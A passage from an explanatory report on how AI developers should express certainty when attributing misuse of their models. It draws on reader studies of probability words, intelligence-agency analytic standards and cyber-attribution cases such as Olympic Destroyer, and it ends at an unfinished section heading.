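Wintle's readers put "likely" at 73% on average, with a standard deviation of 13 points. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about two thirds of them were between 60% and 86%. The spread grows when one claim depends on another. Suppose a developer writes that an operator was likely a contractor and that, if so, the contractor likely worked for a ministry. A reader who takes "likely" as 60% should put the chance that both are true at 36%, while a reader who takes it as 86% should put it at 74%, so they will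 disagree about whether the operator was probably a contractor working for a ministry.

Readers disagreed even more about negative terms. The standard deviation was about 21 points for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Kent had noticed that "improbable" sounds like a dismissal, even though a 30% chance of something important deserves attention. If a developer sees a 30% chance that a state directed the misuse, calling this "unlikely" would mislead many readers, even though the word fits the official scales.

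Readers may understand a numerical range just as well without the word it defines. Mandel and Irwin describe an online experiment in which 1,202 people read a hypothetical intelligence assessment about civilians in danger. The assessment gave the analyst's judgement as a word, a word with its range, or a range alone. Before answering, participants saw NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%, although some of the words-only group saw it without the numbers. In the words-only group, the median estimate was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Participants who saw a range told the two levels of probability apart much better, and adding the word made no significant difference.

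Part of this result probably comes from people who answered 50% because they had no idea. Without them, the medians in the words-only group moved into NATO's ranges. But just over a tenth of that group answered 50% and also gave 50% as both the lowest and the highest value the analyst could have meant. Some people seem not to connect words like "likely" with numbers at all. They scored about as well as everyone else on a numeracy test.

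### "High confidence"

Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, tested whether readers distinguish analytic confidence from likelihood. They ran two experiments, with 481 and 624 participants, and the first included 41 intelligence analysts. Among both analysts and lay readers, the confidence terms shifted the estimate of likelihood more than they changed the width of the range around it. A reader who understood the distinction would respond to higher confidence mainly by giving a narrower range around the same estimate.

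Readers can make the same mistake when Anthropic's reports rate confidence without giving a likelihood. In the Uyghur case, Anthropic had "low confidence" that the operator was a contractor. Many readers will probably take this to mean that the operator was a state body, but Anthropic may have meant only that it had little evidence either way. Readers are also likely to take a "high confidence" attribution as almost certain.

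People's interpretations were also unstable. Irwin and Mandel asked for a best estimate and for lower and upper bounds separately, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the experts and more than half of the other participants gave inconsistent answers for "likely" and "unlikely". Some of the spread in all these experiments may therefore come from individuals whose own interpretation of a word changes from one time to the next.

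Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) got more encouraging results when they separated several meanings of "confidence", such as how reliable the evidence is and how far new information might change the judgement. In their first experiment, each meaning had a distinct effect on how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In their second, people with little experience of assessing uncertainty could consistently tell the meanings apart when making political forecasts.

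These findings do not necessarily conflict with Irwin and Mandel's. People may well be able to use the distinction when someone explains it, but miss it when they see only the phrase "high confidence", as readers of threat reports do. Readers with a background in intelligence may not do much better, since researchers at the National Intelligence University, which is part of the American intelligence community, found that analysts had applied confidence statements inconsistently and that guidance often came only after problems had occurred.

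Most of the lay readers in Irwin and Mandel's experiments preferred numbers to words, while the analysts were about equally divided. Most people in both groups considered the numbers more informative. This fits earlier research in which people preferred to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. In focus groups for the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants generally found concise statements easier to understand. A table that marked each source of uncertainty with plus and minus signs confused the least expert group, who thought that the signs cancelled each other out.

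### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A developer might accept all of this and still worry that a visible "70%" would make its report less credible. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) is the best-known test of that worry. It reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. In the third, participants read a short news article saying that British unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Some saw only that figure. Others also saw a numerical range or one of several other expressions of uncertainty, some of them in words.

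People noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figures and the source only slightly less. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of the drop, while numerical ranges had little or no effect on trust. If the same holds for attributions, a developer would lose little trust by being open about its uncertainty, especially if it gave a number instead of a vague warning.

The unemployment experiment's result may not fully apply to accusations of misuse. A range around an unemployment figure doesn't change the main message that unemployment fell, but a 70% chance that a company ran an operation means a 30% chance that the main message is false. Official statisticians also have no obvious interest in whether the number is high or low, whereas an AI developer may be accusing a competitor. Readers who already distrust the developer might dismiss the accusation because the developer admits doubt,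 or they might find it more believable for that reason. The experiment cannot show which reaction is more common.

### From forecasts to culprits

None of these experiments asked people to interpret a company's claim about who had misused its service. Most of the intelligence experiments used forecasts, whereas an attribution is about something that has already happened and that at least the operator knows. This difference probably has little effect on how people read the words. Kent illustrated "almost certainly" with an analyst who judges an airfield to be military because only military aircraft are parked on it, which is an inference about a present fact from circumstantial evidence. In the 2009 study by Budescu and colleagues, eight of the 13 sentences were about past conditions or the causes of past changes, and the researchers found no systematic differences among sentences that used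 the same term.

The researchers found that people gave "likely" higher values in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold days than in one about a sea-level rise of 4 metres. They suggested that the vagueness of the first event might have affected how people read the probability, although the sentences differed in other ways too. Threat reports often combine a vague probability with a vague description, as in "likely linked to" a government. If one reader accepts that claim and another rejects it, they may disagree about the probability, or about whether selling a single report to a ministry counts as a link. Putting a number beside "likely" would resolve only the disagreement about probability.

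The exact percentages should not be carried over to threat reports. Wintle and colleagues note that their readers put "likely" at 73% on average, while readers in an earlier climate study by Budescu's team put it at 54%, even though the IPCC's official range for the word is higher than the one used in Wintle's study. Differences in subject, sample and how the scale was presented could each explain part of that gap. Both studies found that readers' interpretations varied widely and that printing numbers in the text helped, so those findings are more likely to apply to attributions.

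Politics could also affect how people interpret these terms. Budescu's later climate studies found that people's interpretations correlated with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle's team found no correlation between political orientation and best estimates for its intelligence statements, but it asked only how liberal or conservative people were, not what they thought of the countries concerned. Someone who already regards China as hostile may read "likely" in an attribution to China as a formality.

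The experiments mostly asked readers what the author meant, which can differ from what readers themselves believe. A reader might understand that Anthropic is about 90% sure that a Chinese competitor harvested its model's outputs, and still put the chance at 60% because Anthropic has an interest in the claim. Clearer wording would help such a reader judge how much to discount Anthropic's confidence, but would not lead the reader to discount it less.

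Most participants were volunteers from the public, while the people who act on threat reports are often security staff and officials. Wintle's team found that more numerate readers came closer to the official ranges (a moderate correlation of 0.25), so a technical audience might do somewhat better. The results from the NATO officers and the 41 analysts are less encouraging. All of these readers were also interpreting terms that somebody had defined, or at least had access to a chart that defined them. If a developer has never defined "likely", its own analysts may disagree about the word as much as Kent's board did about "serious possibility".

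## What rules do intelligence agencies follow when they state certainty?

American and British intelligence agencies try to prevent such disagreements by giving their analysts a fixed set of probability words and rules for using them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, set out the main American rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). It has since made two technical amendments, neither of which concerned how analysts state certainty.

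The directive contains nine "tradecraft standards". Analysts should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources;
2. express and explain uncertainty;
3. distinguish information from assumptions and judgements;
4. assess alternative explanations;
5. address what the findings mean for the reader;
6. argue clearly and acknowledge contrary information;
7. explain whether a judgement has changed since earlier reports;
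8. make judgements that are as accurate as possible;
9. use charts, maps or images where they help.

When a judgement depends on an assumption, intelligence analysts should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Anthropic's claim of a Russian state-directed operation in the Central African Republic depended on who controlled Politology, but Anthropic did not explain what would follow if it were wrong about that.

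Under the accuracy standard, analysts should also not avoid a difficult judgement to reduce the risk of being wrong, and should write clearly enough for someone to check later whether they were right. Calling an operation "consistent with" Russian espionage does not meet this standard, because almost no later evidence could prove it wrong.

### Seven levels of probability

American analysts must express probability using one of two sets of seven terms. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British intelligence analysis, describes a similar "yardstick" in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

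| American terms | Range | British terms | Range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
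| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The American ranges meet at their edges, so an 80% judgement could be "likely" or "very likely". The British ranges avoid this by leaving gaps between terms. An analyst whose estimate falls in a gap, such as 78%, presumably picks the nearer term. But 50% is just above the range for "realistic possibility" and below the range for "likely", so an analyst who thinks a contractor and a state body are equally likely to have run an operation has no British term for that.

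The two scales can also make agencies that agree appear to disagree. Suppose analysts in both countries see a 40% chance that a ministry directed an operation. The Americans would call this "unlikely" and the British would call it a "realistic possibility", a phrase much like the "serious possibility" that members of Kent's board interpreted differently. A developer with analysts from several agencies could easily borrow terms from both countries' reports and create the same confusion. ODNI strongly discourages analysts from mixing even its own two sets of terms, and requires a disclaimer if they do.

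PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. This is a fair objection to a single number, since nobody could justify choosing 73% over 71% when judging who employed a hacker. The objection is weaker for ranges, which PHIA itself gives for its terms. In the reader experiments, people understood a term much better when its range was printed beside it.

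### Rating confidence separately

ODNI also asks analysts to explain their confidence in the basis for a judgement, but they must not state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The rule followed complaints from senior officials that such sentences were confusing. In 2013, according to the National Intelligence University, ODNI's Robert Cardillo told analysts writing for the President's Daily Brief to put the two in separate statements, and the 2015 directive extended this to other agencies. In the university's example of good practice, an analyst writes that one country will probably invade another tomorrow. The next sentence states moderate confidence in that judgement and gives the reasons.

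The rule therefore leaves room for both measures in one report, whereas Anthropic gives only one of them for each claim.

The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. It says only that confidence may depend on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of sources, and on how well analysts understand the topic. PHIA is more specific. British analysts rate their confidence using a tool with three criteria: the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. With the rating, they include a statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it.

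The Admiralty code, an older system, applies earlier, when analysts assess a single piece of information. NATO forces use it to rate the source and the information separately, because any source, reliable or not, can supply true or false information. The source gets a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge its reliability. The information gets a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can judge its truth.

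The code is useful for assessing chat logs. A log is excellent evidence of what a user typed, but the user is the source for any claim they make about the outside world. The Russian drone team's claim of funding from the Ministry of Defence might rate F6, since Anthropic had no way to judge the team's honesty or confirm the claim. One rating can also change without the other. When OpenAI found an old post that matched a user's story about a fake obituary, the story became more credible, but OpenAI learned little about whether to trust the user on anything else.

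In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, ran an experiment in which its analysts gave readers the probability of a judgement as a percentage and their confidence in the source material as a letter. The agency later dropped the experiment.

### Confidence in a cyber attribution

In 2018 ODNI published a guide to attributing cyberattacks, which called attribution "difficult but not impossible" (quoted in Eichensehr 2020). ODNI credited almost all successful attributions to the attackers' "operational security errors", mistakes such as revealing a user name or discussing an operation on an insecure channel. The Iranian propagandists who told Claude which institution they worked for made this kind of error.

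An attribution can therefore depend on a few mistakes by the attacker, who can stage them. Eichensehr notes that hackers can fairly easily fake clues such as working hours and language settings to make an operation look like someone else's work, which is called a false flag. In 2015 a group calling itself the "Cyber Caliphate" claimed responsibility for an attack on the French television station TV5Monde and posted Islamic State propaganda on the station's social media accounts. Investigators later attributed the attack to Russia.

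Confidence in an attribution differs from confidence in many forecasts, such as a harvest forecast, because someone may be trying to deceive the analyst. But the changeability that PHIA includes in its ratings matters less for attributions, because who ran a past operation is already settled, even if evidence about it is still coming in.

Sophos, a security company, has adapted the American confidence levels. For "high confidence" it generally expects consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple public and private sources, with few gaps or assumptions. Its analysts must also have found little potential for deception, examined the security industry's long-standing judgements and considered alternatives to them. "Moderate confidence" means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources but lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher rating.

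By this standard, an AI developer whose only evidence is one user's chats would struggle to claim high confidence about who was paying that user. The requirement to examine long-standing judgements would also be useful in cases like GTG-20006, where Anthropic may have relied on public reporting about Midnight Blizzard.

*Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) found that governments included a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few of their public accusations against one another. The agencies' internal rules are therefore a better guide for developers' wording than most governments' public statements.

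### What "confidence" means

In a 2019 paper, the National Intelligence University argued that agencies should seriously consider refining or replacing their confidence levels. It did not settle on either, and also discussed keeping the levels with better guidance or changing nothing. The agencies agreed on three levels but not on the criteria for them. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, while some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

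A deeper problem, according to the paper, is that the same facts affect both measures. A second good source makes a claim more probable and the estimate better founded, so it is hard to say what the confidence level adds. The university considered some combinations impossible, and called it "nonsensical" to write that something will almost certainly happen and then express low confidence in that judgement.

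But a CIA director once gave a president almost exactly that combination. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, recount how Michael Hayden briefed George W. Bush in 2007 about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden had no real doubt that it belonged to a weapons programme, but he could offer that judgement only with low confidence because the agency had not found the other facilities such a programme would need. Bush decided not to strike, because his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, which was hard to demonstrate with a low-confidence estimate.

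The combination of near-certainty and low confidence makes sense if the near-certainty came from general knowledge, such as how few innocent reasons Syria could have for building a secret reactor, and the low confidence reflected the lack of evidence about this particular site. An AI developer could easily be in the same position. An analyst who finds an account compiling files on Uyghur exiles may be almost certain that the Chinese state is the customer, based on what is known about such surveillance in general, even though the account itself contains hardly any evidence of it.

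Friedman and Zeckhauser propose replacing the single rating with answers to three questions: how much the estimate depends on evidence about this case rather than the analyst's prior beliefs, how far reasonable people could disagree about it, and how much further investigation could change it. Barack Obama's advisers disagreed widely about the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put it at 95% and the agency's deputy director at 60%. But by the spring of 2011 the agency had run out of practical ways to learn more, so there was little to gain by waiting, and Obama ordered the raid.

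They tested the idea on 223 officers and officials at the National War College in Washington. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the hostage case, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60% or 75%. The analysts had little or a lot of reliable evidence, disagreed a little or a lot, and did or did not expect that further investigation could substantially change their estimate. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with statements such as one saying that decision makers should gather more information first.

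The prospect of new information affected participants' willingness to wait twice as much as it affected any of their other answers. When the analysts largely agreed, average support for waiting was 4.3 if they did not expect their estimate to change and 5.2 if they thought it could. Disagreement among the analysts made a clear difference only when they did not expect to learn much more, raising support for waiting from 4.3 to 5.0. The effect of the amount of reliable evidence on support for the operation itself was less certain and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

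In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated their confidence in each of the three ways. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. In a quarter of cases, their ratings differed by at least three points on a five-point scale, which a single rating of "moderate" would have hidden.

The War College scenarios were hypothetical, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact size of the effects. Still, the question about further investigation matters in practice for readers of threat reports. A government considering sanctions may want to wait if the developer is expecting another company's records on the same operator, but waiting will gain the government little if the developer has read everything in the account and has no one left to ask.

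### "Low confidence" in the news

In an assessment released in January 2025 and quoted by CBS News, the CIA judged "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was "more likely than a natural origin". Directive 203 bars analysts from combining a confidence level with a likelihood like this in their reports, although this was a public statement. "More likely" is also vague, since it would be true at 51% or at 90%. The CIA added that both explanations remained plausible, so a figure close to 90% is hard to believe.

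Fortune (2025) explained that low confidence suggests evidence that is "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory", but the rating does not distinguish between these situations. Fortune also reported that, according to intelligence officials, the question might never be resolved because the Chinese authorities were not cooperating. Little new information was therefore likely to arrive, so on Friedman and Zeckhauser's measures the judgement would score badly for evidence but might be quite stable, and the "low" rating conveys only the weak evidence.

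Some news coverage made the CIA's assessment sound stronger than it was. CBS opened its report by saying that the CIA believed the virus "most likely originated from a laboratory", rather than giving the agency's comparison, though the same sentence mentioned the low confidence. The *Daily Mail* ran the headline "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab" and called this a stunning reversal. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, judged that the headline misrepresented the assessment. The CIA's view had changed only modestly, and according to CBS the change did not come from any new intelligence.

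High ratings have misled people too, with worse consequences. In 2002 American agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant the claim was about 90% likely to be true, or that it was about 60% likely and most analysts agreed on that estimate. In public debate people treated the claim as a "slam dunk", and hardly anyone, in or out of government, asked which meaning the agencies intended.

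Journalists and politicians will shorten a developer's attribution in the same way. They are more likely to keep a probability than a confidence rating, because "60% likely" fits in a headline and doesn't require explaining a second scale.

### Rules for a company

Most of the agencies' rules would also work for an AI developer, even though it has no classified sources, cannot order anyone to collect more information, and writes for a public that has not been briefed on what its terms mean. It can publish one scale for stating certainty and keep to it, separate what it observed from what it inferred, discuss other explanations, and tell readers when a judgement has changed.

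The same is true of several rules in the *Common Analytical Standards* from PHIA (2025). British analysts keep a fully referenced copy of each assessment, with the main evidence for every judgement and any evidence against it. They should also be able to think of information that would contradict their hypothesis. A developer could do both without publishing anything extra, and a colleague who had not worked on the case could then check whether the evidence for "state-sponsored" was evidence of state orders or funding.

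Britain's Defence Intelligence has used the yardstick in its regular public updates on the war in Ukraine. Defence Intelligence's *communicating probability* uses a chart to explain why the updates use terms such as "realistic possibility". A developer should go further and print the probability range beside the term, because few readers look up a scale on another page.

The rule about using all available sources needs more adjustment for AI developers. American analysts should identify important gaps in their information and work with intelligence collectors to fill them. A developer can ask other companies or the police for help, but they may refuse. The developer should tell readers which gaps remain, such as whether anyone checked the operator's bank records. Otherwise, readers may take "we found no evidence of government direction" to mean that someone made a search that nobody was able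 to make.

The agencies' rules on independence mostly concern politics, whereas a developer's conflicts of interest are more often commercial. ODNI has an ombuds, independent of the rest of the office, who hears analysts' concerns about bias. A developer that accuses its competitors of illicit distillation would benefit from a similar position. The directive also limits personal information to what is necessary for a specific analytic purpose and requires agencies to correct errors in that information. These rules suit cases like that of the two Changsha undergraduates, where a developer may know a person's name long before it knows whom they were working for.

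A company has less reason to copy the confidence rating than the agencies' other rules. An official who receives an assessment marked "moderate" can ask the analyst what that means, but the reader of a threat report cannot. A developer would do better to give the likelihood and then explain in a sentence or two what evidence it has, what is missing and what could change its mind. If it also keeps the rating, it should define the levels and always explain its choice.

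## How strongly can a developer's evidence identify an actor?

Before a developer can put a likelihood on an attribution, it has to judge how well its evidence separates the possible culprits. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a user pays with a card from a Kenyan bank. That is far more probable if the user lives in Kenya than in Russia, so the ratio between those two hypotheses is high. But a ministry employee and an unpaid supporter in Nairobi are about equally likely to have such a card, so the ratio between them is close to 1 and the card doesn't help the developer tell them apart.

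Much of the evidence in a developer's logs is useful for identifying accounts and countries, but much less useful for identifying employers and sponsors. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe a similar pattern in investigations of computer break-ins. They distinguish technical questions (how did the intruders get in?) from operational ones (what kind of attacker would prepare like this?) and strategic ones (who was responsible, and why?). Forensic data often settles the technical questions, but answers to the strategic ones involve far more assumption and judgement. Collecting more technical detail may not help with those, because "exploit code rarely reveals motivation".

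Rid and Buchanan think a wider range of sources does help. In 1998 American investigators discovered intruders in the networks of the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. They began with forensic data, then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. This allowed them to attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states have the resources to investigate the most sophisticated operations this way. But they were writing in 2014, before hackers discussed their work with chatbots. Those conversations give AI developers a source that probably only an intelligence agency could have matched at the time.

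### What each kind of evidence separates

Network data is good for grouping accounts but is poor evidence of who is behind them. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, gives each item of evidence a default rating on the Admiralty code. Data from its own monitoring starts at A for reliability. An IP address starts at 4 for credibility, "doubtfully true", because one address can host many unrelated services and its users change quickly. Payment data can include a name, but sometimes it is the wrong person's. One hacker in Anthropic's September 2026 report ran a shop that sold stolen card records with the cardholders' personal details. If someone used one of those cards to open an account, the developer's records would show the cardholder's name instead of their own.

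Language narrows down where someone grew up or works. In 2014 the security company Kaspersky found spying software containing Spanish slang that it thought a non-native speaker would be very unlikely to use. That pointed to native Spanish speakers, who live in some 20 countries. Faking such traces across months of prompts used to be hard, but a user can now have another model translate each prompt first.

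An actor's working hours help indicate their time zone and, to some extent, whether they are an employee or a hobbyist. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, they pointed out that the officers' servers were active during Shanghai business hours and inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. But Singapore, Manila and Perth are in the same time zone. AI agents also make activity times harder to interpret. In GTG-10007, the case of the hackers in Changsha, some agents kept working while their owners were away. An automated job runs at whatever time somebody scheduled it for, so investigators should rely on when a person was typing.

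The choice of targets can reveal a motive. Rid and Buchanan suggest that an interest in card data points to organised criminals, and an interest in political or military strategy points to intelligence agencies. But an agency and a contractor may want the same files, and sometimes the targets reveal no motive because the attackers broke in wherever they could. Unit 42's analysts check for this possibility by looking for a software flaw that the victims share. Investigators may also assume that the sponsor they expect is responsible. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who discover that a few local Shia activists attacked the state oil company, and assume that Iran directed them without evidence of any orders.

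Shared infrastructure ties one operation to another, because attackers save time and money by reusing servers and software. The rarer the shared item, the stronger the evidence. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had also written a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared key parts that were not widely available. If two operations share only a free hacking tool that thousands of people have downloaded, that is almost no evidence of a link. Even a rare overlap may only mean that two groups have the same supplier. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* (2026) describes hacking groups that give one another access to networks they have already broken into, which makes it harder to tell whose operation it is.

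A developer's best evidence about a user's employer or sponsor is often what the user reveals in prompts. But users may lie to a model for reasons unrelated to investigators. The user designing an anti-torpedo weapon claimed to work in the American defence sector, perhaps to make Claude more willing to help. Threat reports also make it public that developers read the prompts of suspicious accounts, so a careful operator could plant a false employer in their prompts. Details that users give away by accident are better evidence than what they say about themselves. The man behind Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a user name he had used years earlier in a request for technical help, which included an email address with his real name.

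### From a person to an employer

Unlike soldiers and military aircraft, hackers have no uniforms or markings to show whom they work for, and Rid and Buchanan argue that the best way to identify an organisation may be to identify one of its members first. Their main example is a 2014 investigation by the security company CrowdStrike. A researcher noticed that someone using the name "cpyy" was involved in several coordinated break-ins, and used registration data to link the name to a man called Chen Ping. Chen had put photographs in an online folder labelled "office", showing military hats and a building in Shanghai that turned out to be the headquarters of a People's Liberation Army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because several sources agreed, though they report that some leading security companies were more sceptical about research into individuals.

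In GTG-10007, Anthropic traced the activity to two undergraduates but not to an organisation, and it did not state that the Chinese government had directed the group. Its evidence on that question is mixed. The group scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. It also ran 13 AI agents that collected public material, including from American military websites, and related software turned such material into digests that read like intelligence reports. That would make sense if the group had a government customer. But its hands-on break-ins targeted only victims inside China, which a Chinese agency would have less reason to order. Students building a portfolio might have attacked whatever was easiest to reach.

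Evidence that identifies some of the people behind an operation may not identify all of them. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) attributes the hacking to "two Chinese undergraduates", but Anthropic described them as two of several operators. Even if the undergraduates had no employer or client, one of the other operators may have had one.

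### Rules for naming a group

Unit 42 uses fixed steps to stop its analysts from naming a group too early. They start with an activity cluster, which usually needs at least two related events and a written explanation of why the link is more than a coincidence. If they become confident that a single actor is responsible, they promote the cluster to a temporary group, normally after at least six months of observation. A permanent name requires high confidence and strong evidence from several reliable sources, including several items on each of the attacker, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims. A review board with members from different research teams checks each promotion. Wilhoit and Falcone present the framework in *From clusters to actors* as a way to get beyond "guesswork and intuition".

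Identifying an actor can take years. In 2015 Unit 42 reported on Bookworm, malware used against the government of Thailand. In 2023 it linked that activity to a group it calls Stately Taurus, and in 2025 it completed the link between the group and the malware. An AI developer will rarely have even six months, because it wants to close harmful accounts quickly and loses sight of the operator once it does. It can still publish the case as a cluster and wait for the operator to return or for another company to find the same servers.

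The framework has two weaknesses that a developer should avoid copying. First, its labels, like Anthropic's GTG numbers, can suggest a state sponsor before anyone knows who the actor is. The "STA" in CL-STA-0001 stands for a suspected "state-sponsored motivation". Second, analysts rate each item of evidence separately. Unit 42 tells them to look for independent sources, but two good ratings don't show whether the items are independent of each other, and the result can depend heavily on that.

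### An invented example

Suppose a developer finds that someone is using a set of accounts to break into the email of exiled journalists. Its analysts consider three hypotheses, with initial probabilities based on their experience with similar cases: the government of the journalists' home country directed the work (30%), a private group there did it on its own initiative (50%), or somebody elsewhere is imitating the government's hackers (20%).

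The analysts then find three pieces of evidence. The users are active during the home country's office hours, the targets are journalists whom its government has denounced, and a security company lists one of the servers as belonging to a known state group. The analysts estimate how probable each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis.

| | State-directed | Private, same country | Imitator elsewhere |
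|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Office hours | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Target choice | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Infrastructure overlap | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| All four multiplied | 0.0840 | 0.0050 | 0.0024 |
| Final probability | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Final probability without the overlap | 73% | 22% | 5% |

To get the final probabilities, the analysts multiply the numbers in each column and divide each product by the sum of all three. For state direction this is 0.0840 / 0.0914, or about 92%. No single piece of evidence is very strong. Even the overlap, which best separates the government from a private group, is only five times as probable under one as under the other.

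Multiplying in this way assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know which hypothesis is true, and they may not be. Suppose the security company assumed that the state group was behind every attack on these journalists, and so added every server used in those attacks to its list. Then anybody who attacked the journalists for long enough, including a private gang or an imitator, would appear to overlap with the state group, and the analysts would have counted the choice of targets twice. Without the overlap, the probability of state direction falls to about 73%. The overlap may still add some evidence beyond the choice of targets. If it is twice as probable under state direction as under either alternative, even after allowing for the targets, the probability of state direction is about 84%.

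This changes the wording the developer can use, because 92% is "very likely" on the American scale but 73% is only "likely". At 73% there is also a 22% chance that a private group acted alone, which is too high to leave out of the report. If the analysts can't find out how the security company made its list, they should give the lower figure or the whole range, and explain that the difference depends on one server.

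The starting probabilities also matter. Analysts who began with only a 10% chance of state direction and a 70% chance of a private group would raise the chance of state direction to 75% with the overlap and 41% without it. Two careful teams could therefore look at the same logs and disagree about whether the government was probably responsible.

Rid and Buchanan would probably dislike this calculation, because they warn that formal models can suggest more precision than the evidence allows and can "conceal a lack of insight". Nobody has data on how often private hackers in a given country keep office hours. But an analyst who simply feels fairly sure has made the same estimates without writing them down. Writing them down makes it easier to notice that two pieces of evidence are really one, or that nobody has considered whether someone is imitating the actor.

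The table gives low probabilities that an imitator would keep the right hours and choose the right targets, but a skilled imitator would do both on purpose. If the imitator matched the state group on all three kinds of evidence, the probability of state direction would be only 58%, even with the overlap counted in full.

### Olympic Destroyer

The best-known skilled imitation came during the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. On 9 February 2018, around the opening ceremony, malware that researchers called Olympic Destroyer wiped data from thousands of computers that supported the Games. Display monitors shut down, the official website went offline so visitors could not print tickets, and reporters lost WiFi.

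Within days, researchers had found clues to several different culprits. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, examined each one. The malware overwrote large files in the same unusual way as a tool from Lazarus, a group that researchers link to North Korea. It shared 18.5% of its code with a tool of APT3, a Chinese group, but that tool was adapted from a program anyone could download. One function had previously appeared only in the malware of another Chinese group, APT10. Other features resembled NotPetya, which had spread around the world in 2017. Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory and did not allow a clear attribution, and that the attackers had planted some of it. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) had already suggested on 14 February that such a mixture might be a false flag.

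Kaspersky had found a much stronger clue. Windows software built with Microsoft's tools usually includes a hidden record of those tools, called the Rich header. The header in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in Lazarus malware. According to SecurityWeek, it appeared in no other file in Kaspersky's database, so at face value it strongly suggested that Lazarus had made Olympic Destroyer.

Kaspersky's researchers noticed the match on 13 February but did not announce it, because it seemed "too good to be true". Their account, Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header*, explains how they tested it. The header indicated that the program was built with an old version of Microsoft's software, but the program contained code that only a version from 2010 could have produced, so somebody must have copied the header from a Lazarus file. The researchers also found another version of the malware,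 apparently from less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, that had a genuine header. The attackers had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to forge it.

Kaspersky presented the finding on 8 March. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) pointed out that wrongly blaming North Korea could have led to sanctions or war if the United States had done so. In October 2020 an American grand jury charged six officers of Unit 74455 of Russian military intelligence with a series of attacks, including this one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses two of them of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer and says the motive was that a doping scandal had kept Russian athletes from competing under their own flag. The officers are legally presumed innocent unless a court convicts them. An American official quoted by SecureWorld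 said the attempt to blame North Korea failed because researchers eventually attributed the attack to the Russian group.

The header was persuasive because it was rare, which also made it worth forging. Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky told SecurityWeek that, as far as the company knew, nobody had used this kind of evidence for attribution before, but the attackers had predicted that someone would. An analyst who finds a perfect match should therefore estimate how likely an imitator would be to copy that feature, as well as how likely two groups would be to share it by accident.

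The forgery failed because the attackers changed the header but not the rest of the file, which had to agree with it. An AI developer can run similar checks. If a user claims to work for a ministry in Moscow, investigators can compare that claim with details the user had no reason to think about, such as the language of an error message or the time zone in an uploaded file. These details can be faked too, but keeping them all consistent for months is hard.

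### What AI changes

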